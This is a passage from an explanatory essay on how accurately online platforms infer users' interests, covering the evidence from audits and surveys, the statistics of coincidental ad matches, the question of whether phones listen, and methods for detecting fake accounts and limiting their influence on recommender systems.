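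Some companies let users see the interests that advertisers can use to reach them. Bashir and colleagues showed each participant 20 interests drawn at random from that person's profiles at Google, Facebook and eXelate. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 per cent of them. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person and eXelate nine, but no company's list was noticeably more relevant than the others'.

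Pew Research Center's *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019) seems to give a more favourable picture. Pew directed adult American Facebook users to the page that showed how the site had categorised them. According to Courthouse News, 59 per cent said the categories described them accurately. WARC reports that 27 per cent said they did not. It also reports that Facebook had given 51 per cent of users a political label, and that about three-quarters of those users called the label very or somewhat accurate.

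Pew's respondents judged their list of interests as a whole, which is closer to measuring recall, while Bashir's participants judged interests one at a time, which measures precision. Someone with 500 listed interests, of which 150 are right, may well find the list a fair description because it includes most of what they care about, but would reject most of the interests if asked about each one.

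Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players*, collected many more ratings. They had 154 people from 25 countries score 45,310 interests from one to five stars, without telling them which company had assigned each one. If four or five stars count as relevant, 42 per cent of the interests assigned by LinkedIn were relevant, compared with 40 per cent for Google, 39 per cent for Facebook and 37 per cent for Twitter. A simple list of the 25 most frequent topics of the websites each person had visited in the previous two months did better than all four companies, at 47 per cent.

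These figures should also be compared with a base rate, such as how people would score interests taken from a stranger's profile. A score of 40 per cent would be good if people found 10 per cent of the stranger's interests relevant, but poor if they found 35 per cent relevant. The headline figures do not include this comparison, but Caravaca and colleagues found that interests shared by more users tended to get higher scores. Broad interests such as music or food fit almost anyone, which probably also helps explain why the simple method did well.

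On Facebook, 62 per cent of the interests that advertisers had used to target the ads participants saw were relevant, compared with 39 per cent of all listed interests. Caravaca and colleagues took this as evidence that the companies know which interests are relevant and don't tell users. That may be true, but advertisers also choose popular interests. The median interest behind a Facebook ad had a worldwide audience of 180 million, compared with 50 million for all listed interests. Some of the difference in relevance could therefore occur even if Facebook didn't know which interests were relevant.

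### Why Google does so well on age and gender

Google's labels for age and gender are far more accurate than the brokers' were. *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) followed the Google profiles of 158 Americans for a week in late 2022. Google was right about gender for 95 per cent of the people it had labelled and about age for 89 per cent. It misclassified all four non-binary participants whose gender label the researchers could check. Caravaca and colleagues found accuracy of 94 per cent for gender and 84 per cent for age.

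This is weak evidence that Google can infer age and gender from behaviour, because many people enter both when they open an account. Other attributes are probably a better test, and Google did less well on them. In Caravaca's study, it was right about whether someone was a parent in 73 per cent of cases, about home ownership in 66 per cent and about relationship status in 62 per cent. Google classed people only as homeowners or renters, so if two-thirds of the participants rented, it could have reached the same 66 per cent by calling everyone a renter.

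A profile page may also leave out some of what a company has inferred. Reitinger and colleagues used their own program to infer interests from the pages participants visited. On average, 9 per cent of each person's inferred interests concerned sensitive subjects, compared with 3 per cent of the interests on Google's page. Google may avoid inferring such interests, or it may infer them and not display them. Either way, an audit of the page can test only the interests it shows.

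### What ordinary text gives away

People's writing style also reveals personal attributes. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that inferred the age and gender of bloggers from 71,000 blogs, using clues such as parts of speech and common function words. Researchers had to train earlier programs of this kind on text by people whose attributes they already knew. A large language model can often make such an inference without training for that task, because the text it was trained on contains so much about how and where people live.

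*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. The writer names no city, but Melbourne is known for this manoeuvre, a right turn from the left-hand lane. The researchers gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right about 85 per cent of the time on its first guess and about 95 per cent of the time within three guesses.

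The correct answers came from human readers, who worked them out from the Reddit users' posts with the help of search engines, rather than from the users themselves. The 85 per cent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about attributes the reader could work out. It doesn't show how often the model would be right about a randomly chosen person, who may have written nothing that reveals their income or birthplace. But GPT-4 did the work far faster and more cheaply than people could, so a company could apply it to millions of users.

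Chatbot conversations are an obvious source of such text. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads people see. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT relevant to the current conversation and would not sell users' data to advertisers. Choosing an ad only from the current conversation is close to contextual targeting, while Meta's plan adds to the company's record of a person.

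Neither announcement said how accurate the resulting estimates would be. A chatbot company may also have the problem Amazon had with Everett-Church's baby book, because people ask questions on behalf of friends, children and characters in their novels.

### The pregnant teenager and the coupons

The best-known story of a company being right about a customer is about the American retailer Target. The journalist Charles Duhigg told it in 2012, in the *New York Times Magazine* and in his book *The Power of Habit*. A man complained at a Target store near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and when he phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father told him that she was pregnant.

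The Target story combines a prediction programme with an anecdote, and the evidence for the programme is much better. Duhigg interviewed Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, who described how he had built it. Women who signed up for Target's baby-shower registry gave their due dates, so Pole could look for changes in what they bought while pregnant, such as more unscented lotion. He found about 25 products that he could use together to give each shopper a pregnancy score. Kosinski and colleagues cite Duhigg's book as evidence that shopping records can reveal something a customer has not disclosed.

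Duhigg relied on an employee who had taken part in the conversation for the anecdote. Duhigg did not name the family, and he did not say what the daughter had bought or whether her pregnancy score was why she received the coupons.

Even if every detail is true, the story describes a single correct flag. To calculate the programme's precision, we would also need to know how many women received the same coupons and were not pregnant. Most of those women probably threw the coupons away, and none would have made a memorable story. Suppose Target had sent baby coupons to every woman in the area. Some would have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers did not know, and one of those fathers might have complained to the manager, even though the coupons would have matched his daughter's pregnancy only by luck.

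Duhigg also reported that Target learned to hide its guesses because some women were upset when the company seemed to know they were pregnant. It began to put ads for baby products next to ads for things like lawn mowers so that the selection would look random. A customer could then no longer tell from the coupons whether Target had guessed anything about her.

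## How can someone outside the company tell a planted result from a real inference?

Like Target's customers, anyone who sees a surprisingly apt ad or recommendation has to guess why they got it. Suppose Ruth tells a friend over dinner that she would like to go camping, and three days later her phone shows her an ad for tents. She may conclude that a company found out about her plans, but the ad could have reached her in other ways.

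| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| True inference | Ruth looked up campsites, and an ad company inferred that she was planning a trip | Tent ads become rarer after she deletes those searches |
| Planted input | A page she opened loaded a tent shop's site in an invisible frame | The ad company's record of her contains a visit she did not make |
| Coincidence | The shop was advertising to everyone that week | People who never camp see the ad just as often |
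| Selective memory | She had been seeing tent ads for weeks and noticed one only after the dinner | A complete log of her ads shows no increase after the dinner |
| A change in Ruth | Tent ads gave her the idea of going camping | The log shows tent ads before she had any interest in camping |

More than one of these can be true at once. A true inference and a planted visit are the hardest to tell apart, because an ad company that responds to visits will show the same ad after either.

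### How much a single match proves

Suppose Ruth sees 200 ads a day, and one ad in 1,000 is for tents, whoever is looking. In a week she sees 1,400 ads. The chance that at least one of them is for tents is

$$1-0.999^{1400}\approx 75\%.$$

She will therefore probably see a tent ad within a week of the dinner even if no company has inferred anything about her. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that an ad company has picked up on her plans, and that if it has, a tent ad is certain to follow. After she sees one, the chance should rise only to

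$$\frac{0.10\times 1}{0.10\times 1+0.90\times 0.75}\approx 13\%.$$

Five tent ads in a week would be much better evidence. Five would appear by coincidence only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so if targeting were sure to produce five, her 10 per cent estimate should rise to nearly 90. But this calculation is only valid if the ads are independent, and advertisers buy ads in bulk. A camping shop with a June campaign could easily show Ruth the same ad five times without knowing anything about her. She would need to know how many tent ads similar people saw that week, not just the yearly average.

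If Ruth mentions 20 subjects in a week, and ads for each are as common as tent ads, she will see ads for about 15 of them by chance. She is likely to remember those matches and forget the ad for car tyres that followed a conversation about tents. Even unlikely matches happen to some people. If only one ad in 100,000 is for violin repairs, a person who has just mentioned a broken violin has a 1.4 per cent chance of seeing one within a week. Among a million such people, about 14,000 would see one, and some of them would post about it online.

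### Coincidence in real feeds

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, measured a coincidence rate of this kind. They used viewing histories that TikTok users had requested under European law and donated to researchers. For each of 220 people, they took the first 1,000 videos and counted a video as personalised if it was connected to something the person had done earlier, for example if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked. On average, slightly more than half of the videos counted as personalised.

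The researchers then shuffled the videos between users, so that each person's history contained videos TikTok had chosen for other people. About 20 per cent still counted as personalised, though only by coincidence. Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok had personalised between 30 and 50 per cent of the videos. A single estimate is also possible. If $p$ is the share TikTok really personalised, and coincidence connects 20 per cent of the rest to the user's history, then

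$$p+0.20(1-p)=0.50,\qquad p\approx 38\%.$$

The researchers also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked or followed according to fixed probabilities, regardless of a video's subject. About 31 per cent of their videos counted as personalised, a higher share than in the shuffled histories. TikTok may have been adapting to the accounts' arbitrary behaviour, which reflected no real person's interests.

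Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that liking and following were the main causes of personalisation, because people with more personalised feeds did more of both. This is weak evidence because likes and follows were part of the rule for deciding whether a video was personalised. Someone who liked many videos would have had more connections to later ones even in a shuffled history.

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) argues that studies using data donated by real users are essential because automated accounts lack those users' authenticity and diversity. But real users differ from one another in many ways at once. If people who like more camping videos also see more tent ads, the cause may be their likes, their searches, their age or their friends. To find out what a single signal does, a researcher has to change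 it and keep everything else the same.

### How a controlled test works

Researchers usually create at least two new test personas, which are artificial accounts with scripted behaviour. The accounts have the same age, location and type of device, and they run at the same time so that they encounter the same ad campaigns. One sends a single extra signal, such as a visit to a tent shop, and the other is the control. The researchers compare what the two receive, then repeat the test with new pairs, because feeds vary even between accounts that behave identically.

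Some studies use artificial accounts to observe recommendations without testing what changes them. For *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), researchers sent browsers without cookies to YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each browser let YouTube play four more videos automatically while the researchers recorded the recommendations beside them. They describe this as a systematic observation rather than a classical experiment because they did not assign different treatments. The study shows what YouTube could recommend to a new visitor, but not which of the visitor's actions would change those recommendations.

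In *I Always Feel Like Somebody's Watching Me* (2015), Carrascosa, Mikians and colleagues used personas to detect behavioural targeting. Each persona was an automated browser with at least ten websites to visit on a single interest, such as cooking or motor sports. Between these visits it opened weather sites, where the researchers recorded the ads. They chose weather sites because ads that match the subject of a weather page are easy to recognise and exclude.

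The researchers decided against training each persona first and then sending it only to weather sites, because visiting several weather sites in a row "fooled" the ad companies into treating the browser as a person interested in weather.

To isolate behavioural targeting, Carrascosa and colleagues removed three groups of ads:

- ads for websites the persona had already visited, which were probably re-marketing
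- ads that also appeared in a control browser that deleted its cookies after every page
- ads that also went to personas with unrelated interests, which probably depended on location or demographics

The researchers then counted how many of the remaining ads led to websites that shared a keyword with the persona's subject. For a persona interested in swimming pools, the share was 17 per cent after they removed re-marketing ads, 75 per cent after the comparison with the control browser, and 97 per cent after the comparison with other personas.

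The 97 per cent covers only the ads that remained after filtering. Once the researchers had removed re-marketing, the ads led to 381 different pages, and the two comparisons eliminated all but 27 of them. The 17 per cent is closer to what a person using that browser would have seen. A single pool company accounted for 1,195 of the 1,358 ads that led to the ten most frequent destinations. The test is convincing evidence that visits to pool websites brought pool ads, but the size of the effect depended heavily on whether one company was buying ads.

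Carrascosa and colleagues report that for half of their 51 ordinary personas, between 26 and 63 per cent of the ads were behavioural, averaged over different filters and ways of assigning keywords. They also give a median of 23 per cent, so the range for the upper half should probably start there. Personas tended to receive more behavioural ads if advertisers paid more for their interests, with a correlation of about 0.4. For half of another 21 personas with sensitive interests, such as a religion or an illness, between 10 and 40 per cent of the ads were behavioural, although European law restricted the use of such information.

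The method was fairly reliable at recognising behavioural ads. Two people classified the ads' destinations by hand for a few personas, and the program agreed with them at least 94 per cent of the time. It did worst on a persona interested in yards and patios, where it counted about a quarter of the unrelated destinations as behavioural.

### Giving two accounts the same past

Matched controls are harder to create on TikTok because each account's behaviour depends on the videos it is shown. Two new accounts with the same instructions see different videos, watch different ones to the end, and soon have different histories. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran two accounts that behaved identically at the same time. The hashtags in the two feeds were only about 10 per cent similar.

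In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied one account's viewing record to new accounts so that all of them started with the same history. To test the method, they had one account watch cooking videos and made four copies of it. TikTok offered each copy about as many cooking videos as it offered the original, and far more than it offered three accounts with no history.

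In the main experiments, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through 200 videos in its feed. It watched those on the topic and skipped the rest. A control account skipped everything.

| Topic | Share of the trained account's feed | Share of the control account's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |

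The control column is a measured base rate. About one in 12 videos shown to an account that had watched nothing was about cooking, so a person who has just thought about cooking and then sees a cooking video has little reason to be impressed.

Kaplan and colleagues then used the copies to test how TikTok responds when an interest ends. Among copies of an account trained on cooking, those that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5 per cent cooking videos, those that skipped them got 16 per cent, and those that marked them "Not Interested" got less than 5 per cent. Across 15 experiments, five on each topic, "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five.

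In a final phase, some accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again. In 11 of the 15 experiments, they soon received significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. A topic's return to a feed may therefore reflect a few recent viewings rather than a lasting interest that TikTok had kept on record.

### Why one pair of accounts is not enough

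In their relapse test, Kaplan and colleagues compared one account with another and treated each video as a separate observation. But one early recommendation can influence many later ones, so an ordinary difference between two accounts can look like an effect of their behaviour. Although the accounts were copies with the same history, each had gone through 200 more videos of its own by the final phase. Agreement between repeated experiments is therefore better evidence than the statistical significance of any one comparison.

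Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, show how much identical accounts can differ. They ran 56 automated TikTok accounts on phones, two for every combination of settings. Both accounts in one pair were named Jacob, had an age of 26 and were instructed only to scroll. Ads made up 26.0 per cent of the 1,400 videos on one account and 20.2 per cent of the 1,196 on the other. That difference would be highly significant in a test that treated every video as independent, although the researchers had treated both accounts the same way.

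Sabri and colleagues instead treated each account as one observation. Accounts that liked or shared videos saw significantly more ads than accounts that only scrolled. On average, ads made up 25.7 per cent of what the scrolling accounts saw, compared with 30.8 per cent for accounts that liked videos and 35.2 per cent for accounts that shared them. Commenting made almost no difference.

They also tested whether TikTok shows more ads to people with cheaper phones, which could be a sign that it guesses income. Ads made up 33.9 per cent of videos on an $80 phone, 31.5 per cent on a mid-priced one and 29.1 per cent on the most expensive. With only eight accounts on each type of phone, the trend was not statistically significant, so the paper's section heading, "More expensive devices received fewer ads", is true of these phones but may not hold in general. The phones also differed in more than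 price, so even a clear result would not have shown that TikTok was responding to price.

Results can also go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier TikTok studies more than three years after the first of them. The earlier studies had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching did. TikTok may have changed, but the videos and some of the methods had changed too. The results also depended heavily on the measure used. Moving an account to another country changed its feed drastically by a strict measure of similarity, but only modestly by a more lenient one.

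A planted signal may also fail to reach the system. Mosnar and colleagues requested TikTok's records of their automated accounts and found that the viewing histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. If a study finds that liking has no effect, the reason may therefore be that TikTok never recorded the likes.

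One precaution is to confirm that the system has registered the planted interest before starting the main test. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers had accounts watch partisan channels, then checked the political leaning of the videos TikTok recommended to them. After this check, they compared the order in which TikTok showed comments to the different accounts.

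### A test that works by fooling the system

A persona test succeeds by deceiving the system it studies. The researchers fooled the ad companies with the swimming-pool browser, since nobody using it wanted a pool.

In the notation of the counterfactual test, a persona test sets the record $x$ directly and observes the estimate $h(x)$. It can show that visits to pool websites lead to pool ads, but not how often real visitors to those sites want a pool. That depends on $g$, the way people's interests shape their records, and researchers have to ask real people about it. A system could respond strongly to every signal in a persona test and still be wrong about most of its users.

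Ruth cannot tell from a tent ad alone whether the company has made a sound inference or responded to a planted visit. She needs to look at the record behind the ad. Many services show users some of their history, and she may find a search or purchase she does not recognise. But an unfamiliar entry could also come from a relative who used her laptop.

A company's own explanation may not help much. Sabri and colleagues cite research by Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, who found that up to 40 per cent of TikTok's explanations for recommended videos were wrong. TikTok could say it recommended a video because the user had commented on similar ones, even when the account had never commented on anything. Partly for this reason, Sabri and colleagues did not rely on TikTok's explanations for ads.

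If Ruth does find suspicious visits, a researcher could in principle run a better test with copies of her account, giving one set her full history and another set the same history without those visits. If only the first set received tent ads, the visits would have caused them. If both sets did, the rest of her history would be enough to produce the ads, and they might reflect a real interest even though somebody had also planted evidence of it. The researcher would need many copies, as the two Jacobs illustrate. The test would work only if the service accepted the copied histories as real, and it would not identify who made the visits.

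### Do phones listen to conversations?

Many people believe that their phones listen to them, often because of an experience like Ruth's. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called this a "persistent rumor" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018). People who believe it can usually point to a real ad and a real conversation, but they lack a control, such as a similar person who did not have the conversation.

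The conversation and the ad may also have a common cause. Ruth mentioned camping because she was already thinking about it, and she may have already looked up campsites or opened an email from an outdoor shop. Her friend may have searched for tents after dinner, and ad companies sometimes connect people or devices that share a network. In these cases, a company could be right about Ruth without having heard the conversation.

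According to TechTarget, *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined 17,260 Android apps and found no evidence that any of them secretly switched on the microphone and sent out recordings. TechTarget's *Risk & Repeat* reports that a few apps did record video of users' screens and send it to other companies.

This makes routine secret recording by ordinary apps less likely, but it doesn't rule out every way of listening. A search for outgoing recordings could miss an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. The study is also eight years old and did not cover phone manufacturers' own software. Pan and colleagues point out that some apps had earlier used microphones to detect ultrasonic beacons, which are sounds too high for people to hear. An app can therefore use a microphone for tracking without recording any conversation.

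Smart speakers differ from phones because people talk to them on purpose. In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Umar Iqbal and colleagues (2023) gave personas different interests by using voice apps on Amazon's Echo speakers, then compared the ads and bids that each persona attracted. They found that Amazon inferred interests from these interactions and used those interests to choose ads. Because the personas were giving the speaker commands, the study is not evidence that Amazon chose ads from conversations the speaker overheard.

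The marketing industry has encouraged the belief that phones listen to conversations. In 2023, Cox Media Group, an American broadcaster with an advertising business, began selling local businesses a service called "Active Listening". The company claimed to use AI to find likely customers from conversations near their smart devices. It wrote on its website, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely," according to CNA's *Cox Media fined for claiming it used AI to track consumer conversations*.

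In May 2026 the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the service used no voice data at all. According to its complaints, Cox and two smaller firms were reselling data brokers' email lists at a large markup, and the service did not accurately place ads in the areas customers had chosen. The firms had also claimed that consumers agreed to the listening by accepting various apps' terms of service.

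The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000, and the FTC made the orders final on 27 August 2026. Cox said it had relied on an outside vendor's marketing materials and had stopped using the product. Cox had directly misled its business customers, who paid for a targeting method that, according to the FTC, did not exist. To someone who saw the sales pitch and then a relevant ad, the pitch would have looked like the industry's own confirmation that the method was real.

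The case concerns one product, and the FTC's account consists of allegations, which the firms settled. IBTimes UK's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group $880,000 Over Fake Phone Microphone Active Listening* (2026) ends with the claim that readers' phones were never listening. That goes well beyond the evidence, since the FTC did not investigate every phone and app. The case does show that a company's claim to have listened is poor evidence that it did.

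A direct test would use the same design as the other persona studies. A researcher could set up 40 identical new phones, play recorded conversations about tents near 20 of them and about gardening near the other 20, and never search for either topic. At the rate in Ruth's example, each group would receive about 28 tent ads in a week by coincidence. Chance could explain 32 in the tent group, but 60 would make listening a serious possibility. Because ads come in campaigns, the researcher should then swap the recordings and repeat the test.

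### Guesses that change the person

A recommendation can also change Ruth's interest in camping, which so far has been a fixed fact for a company to discover or miss. If tent ads gave her the idea of camping, an outsider who compared her profile with her plans would find that the two matched and might credit the system with predicting her interest.

Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested whether predicted ratings influence people's own ratings by asking them to re-rate films. Beside some films they showed a prediction that matched the person's earlier rating, and beside others a prediction one star too high or too low. They found that people shifted their ratings towards the manipulated predictions. They could detect this by comparing the new ratings with the earlier ones, which the false predictions could not have affected.

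The shift in ratings makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a woman would give a film three stars without seeing a prediction. The system shows her a prediction of four, and she gives the film 3.4. The company records an error of 0.6 stars when the true error was one star. The company then trains its next model on the 3.4, so the wrong prediction becomes part of the evidence about her taste.

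Targeted ads can affect how people see themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) found that people treat an ad as a label for themselves if they believe the advertiser chose it because of their browsing. People who thought an ad for an environmentally friendly product was targeted at them came to see themselves as greener and became more interested in buying the product. The same ad had less effect on people who did not think it was targeted. The label also had to be plausible given the person's past behavior, so an ad is more likely to strengthen a slight interest than to create one.

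In 2014 the dating site OkCupid disclosed a similar test, which it had run on its users without asking them. It had told some pairs with low compatibility scores that they were an excellent match. These pairs were more likely to start a conversation and keep it going than similar pairs who saw their real scores. If OkCupid had judged its formula only by whether highly rated pairs talked to each other, the false scores would have seemed partly right. However, a longer exchange of messages does not show that two people suit each other, and people who are told they are compatible may try harder.

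A system can also seem to confirm its guesses about a user whose interests haven't changed. Sabri and colleagues found that the share of ads on their TikTok accounts rose as the accounts watched more videos. They suggest a possible loop in which an account that interacts with a random tenth of its videos interacts with more ads when it sees more of them, and TikTok may respond by showing it still more, even though the account never had any interest in advertising.

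The loop is plausible, but their evidence for it is weak. Ads made up a larger share of the videos shown to accounts that interacted with more ads, with a correlation of 0.76. But an account that reacts to videos at random will react to more ads whenever it receives more, even if TikTok ignores those reactions. TikTok may also plan to show new users few ads and add more later, as Sabri and colleagues acknowledge. To separate these explanations, a researcher could have some accounts react only to ads and others only to ordinary videos.

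With real people, it is safest to measure their interests before they see the system's guess, as Cosley and colleagues could by using earlier ratings. A researcher could ask volunteers how much they want to go camping, show tent ads to a random half of them, and ask everyone again a month later. A researcher who only asks people at the end whether their ad profiles are correct will count interests the ads created as ones the company discovered.

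## Can the company itself tell manipulation from honest behaviour?

On 6 December 2002, Amazon removed a link to a sex manual for men from the page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, a guide by the televangelist Pat Robertson. The link had appeared under "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items". CNET reported the removal in "Amazon blushes over sex link gaffe", and Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!* repeats its account. Amazon's spokeswoman, Patty Smith, said that the company had investigated and that the link did not come from hundreds of customers visiting both items. She did not say who or what had caused it. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, call the incident manipulation, though they allow that the motive may not have been commercial.

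Suppose Amazon's log showed that a visitor opened Robertson's book at 2.02 p.m. and the manual at 2.03. That record could come from a prankster, a gay Christian who wanted both books, or two people sharing a family computer. Once the manual appeared on the book's page, the record could also come from anyone who clicked on it out of curiosity. A planted link can therefore attract real co-visits that then support it.

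Amazon had more than a single record to examine. It could count the visitors, see whether they shared an address, and check whether any of them had bought either book. A company can tell from such a log that ten people, not hundreds, produced a link, but not why they did it, and ten honest customers may be enough to link two books that few people look at. Smith explained the removal by calling the pair "a rather curious juxtaposition". A company that removes links because they look odd will also remove some true ones, which hurts customers with unusual combinations of interests.

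### What detectors look for

The simplest detectors score each account by statistics of its ratings. One common score measures how far the account departs from the average opinion, with extra weight for items that few people have rated:

$$\text{score}(u)=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{m_i}.$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ has rated, $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating and $m_i$ is the number of ratings it has. Suppose ten readers each gave an obscure novel 2 out of 5. A fake account that rates it 5 adds $3/10=0.3$ to its sum. A real user who gives 5 to a bestseller with 1,000 ratings and an average of 3.5 adds $1.5/1000=0.0015$.

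The score assumes that the attack has not yet changed the average. After 20 fake accounts have rated the novel 5, its average is 4.0 over 30 ratings. The novel then adds $1/30$ to each fake account's score and $2/30$ to the score of each of the ten real readers, so on this book the honest readers look twice as suspicious as the attackers.

Another kind of detector uses principal component analysis, which summarises a large table by its few strongest patterns. People who like one horror film tend to like others, so a few patterns explain much of what real users do. An account whose filler ratings are random fits none of them, and the detector flags the accounts that the main patterns explain worst. Because it assumes that real people share some tastes with others and that fake accounts don't, it can wrongly flag a person with very eclectic taste and miss an attacker who copies a real user's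 public ratings and adds the target item.

Some detectors look for groups of accounts instead, such as 40 that rated the same five products in the same week. They can catch accounts that would each pass as normal, but they can also flag honest people who act together, such as members of a reading group or the fans who add a song to their playlists. An attacker can avoid detection by spreading the activity over more items and more weeks, as Michael Smith did with his streams, though this makes the attack slower or more expensive.

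Graph methods use links that are harder to fake, usually friendships in a social network. An attacker can create a million accounts and make them all friends with one another, but a real person has to accept each friendship with a fake account. The fake accounts therefore form a large cluster with few links to everyone else. If there are $g$ such links, the best methods let in on the order of $g$ fake accounts, however many the attacker has created.

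Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil* (2009), argue that this limit is too loose for recommenders because so few people vote on any one item. Suppose a service has a million honest users with ten friends each, and 1 per cent of them vote on a typical item, giving it 10,000 honest votes. An attacker who takes over 0.1 per cent of the honest accounts controls 1,000 accounts with about 10,000 friendships. The method may then admit 10,000 fake accounts, enough to match the honest vote on every item.

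Attackers can adapt to each kind of detector, so a detector that caught last year's attacks may miss this year's. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this a "cat-and-mouse game" and propose a recommender with a proof of robustness as a way out of it.

### Why most flagged accounts can be honest

Even a good detector has trouble when fake accounts are rare. Take a service with a million accounts, of which 0.05 per cent are fake, the smallest share used in the IndirectAD experiments. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 475 of the 500 fake accounts and 19,990 of the 999,500 honest ones:

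$$\frac{475}{475+19{,}990}\approx 2.3\%.$$

About 98 of every 100 flagged accounts belong to honest people. The detector is still useful, since a flagged account is 46 times as likely to be fake as one picked at random. But if the company deletes every flagged account, it will remove 19,990 honest customers along with 475 fakes, and 25 fakes will remain.

For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one honest account in 2,100. The company could set a higher threshold, but it would miss more fakes. It could also give the flagged accounts a second check. If that check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave 451 fake accounts and 400 honest ones, so slightly more than half of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes are likely to be related, because both checks may flag the same honest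 people for having unusual taste in films.

The company can do much better by looking where an attack would have an effect. In the example of the obscure novel, 30 accounts have rated the book and 20 are fake. The same detector, applied only to those 30, would flag 19 fakes and, on average, 0.2 honest readers. A sudden rise in interest in one product is therefore a sensible place to start, but a real success looks much the same at first, and an attacker who promotes the product slowly may never cause a visible jump.

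The 95 per cent in this example is also hard to verify, because measuring how many fakes a detector catches requires already knowing which accounts are fake. Researchers usually know because they made the fakes themselves. A company can use accounts that it has caught or whose owners have confessed, but those are the easier ones to catch. Nobody can count the fake accounts that have never aroused suspicion, so the true catch rate may be well below the measured one.

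### Limiting influence instead of finding fakes

A company may not need to know which accounts are fake if no account can do much harm. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, an algorithm based on this idea that they had introduced in 2007. It works on top of an ordinary recommender and limits each rater's influence over a person's recommendations to what that rater has earned by being useful to that person.

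The company first chooses $n$, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, and $c$, the total damage it will accept from all of them. Damage is the increase in the error of the predictions that one user receives, added up over all items. Each rater starts with a credit of $c/n$.

In a simple version with squared errors, the system predicts the chance that Ana will like a film, and each rater $j$ has credit $C_j$ with her.

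1. Before counting $j$'s rating, the system predicts $p$. If it counted the rating in full, it would predict $q$.
2. The system moves only part of the way, to $p'=p+\beta(q-p)$, where $\beta$ is the smaller of $C_j$ and 1.
3. Ana watches the film and reports $y$, which is 1 if she liked it and 0 if not.
4. The system adds $(p-y)^2-(p'-y)^2$ to $j$'s credit. The credit rises if the rating brought the prediction closer to Ana's opinion and falls if it did the opposite.

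Moving a fraction $\beta$ of the way can increase the squared error by at most $\beta$, and $\beta$ is never more than the rater's credit. The credit therefore cannot fall below zero. An account can do as much harm as it has previously done good, plus $c/n$, so its net damage never exceeds $c/n$. For $n$ fake accounts the total is at most

$$n\times\frac{c}{n}=c.$$

Suppose $n$ is 500 and $c$ is 5, so a new rater starts with a credit of 0.01. The system estimates a 40 per cent chance that Ana will like a film. At full influence, the new rater's opinion would raise this to 80 per cent, but with a credit of 0.01 it raises it only to 40.4 per cent. If Ana likes the film, the prediction's error falls from 0.3600 to 0.3552, and the rater's credit rises to about 0.015. If every later rating helps in the same way, the credit grows by nearly half each time, and the rater has full influence after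 13 ratings.

The order of the ratings matters because the system credits each rater only for the change their own rating made. A fake account that copies earlier raters to look honest therefore gains little credit. Resnick and Sami compare this to a prediction market, where a trader who repeats what the price already reflects earns nothing. They also show that a rater who wants as much influence as possible should rate honestly, so the limits do not give real users a new reason to distort their ratings.

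However, the limit applies to net damage, not to each item. An attacker could give Ana good advice about 13 films they have no stake in, then use the resulting credit to promote one bad film they are selling. By the algorithm's measure, Ana is better off overall. The attacker may also benefit, since one sale could be worth far more than the effort of rating 13 films.

The credit also applies only to Ana, or to a group of users who all get the same recommendations. If she and the rater have only four films in common, the rater can never gain more than a small fraction of full influence over her predictions, however good the rater's taste. Combining evidence from many users would help, but Resnick and Sami list how to do this safely as an open problem.

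### What honest newcomers lose

A recommender that ignored all ratings could not be manipulated through them, but it would be useless. The Influence Limiter ignores part of what each new rater contributes, even when the rater is honest. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the total information lost per honest rater is at most of the order of $\log(n/c)$. This loss amounts to the extra prediction error from not fully using the rater's opinions.

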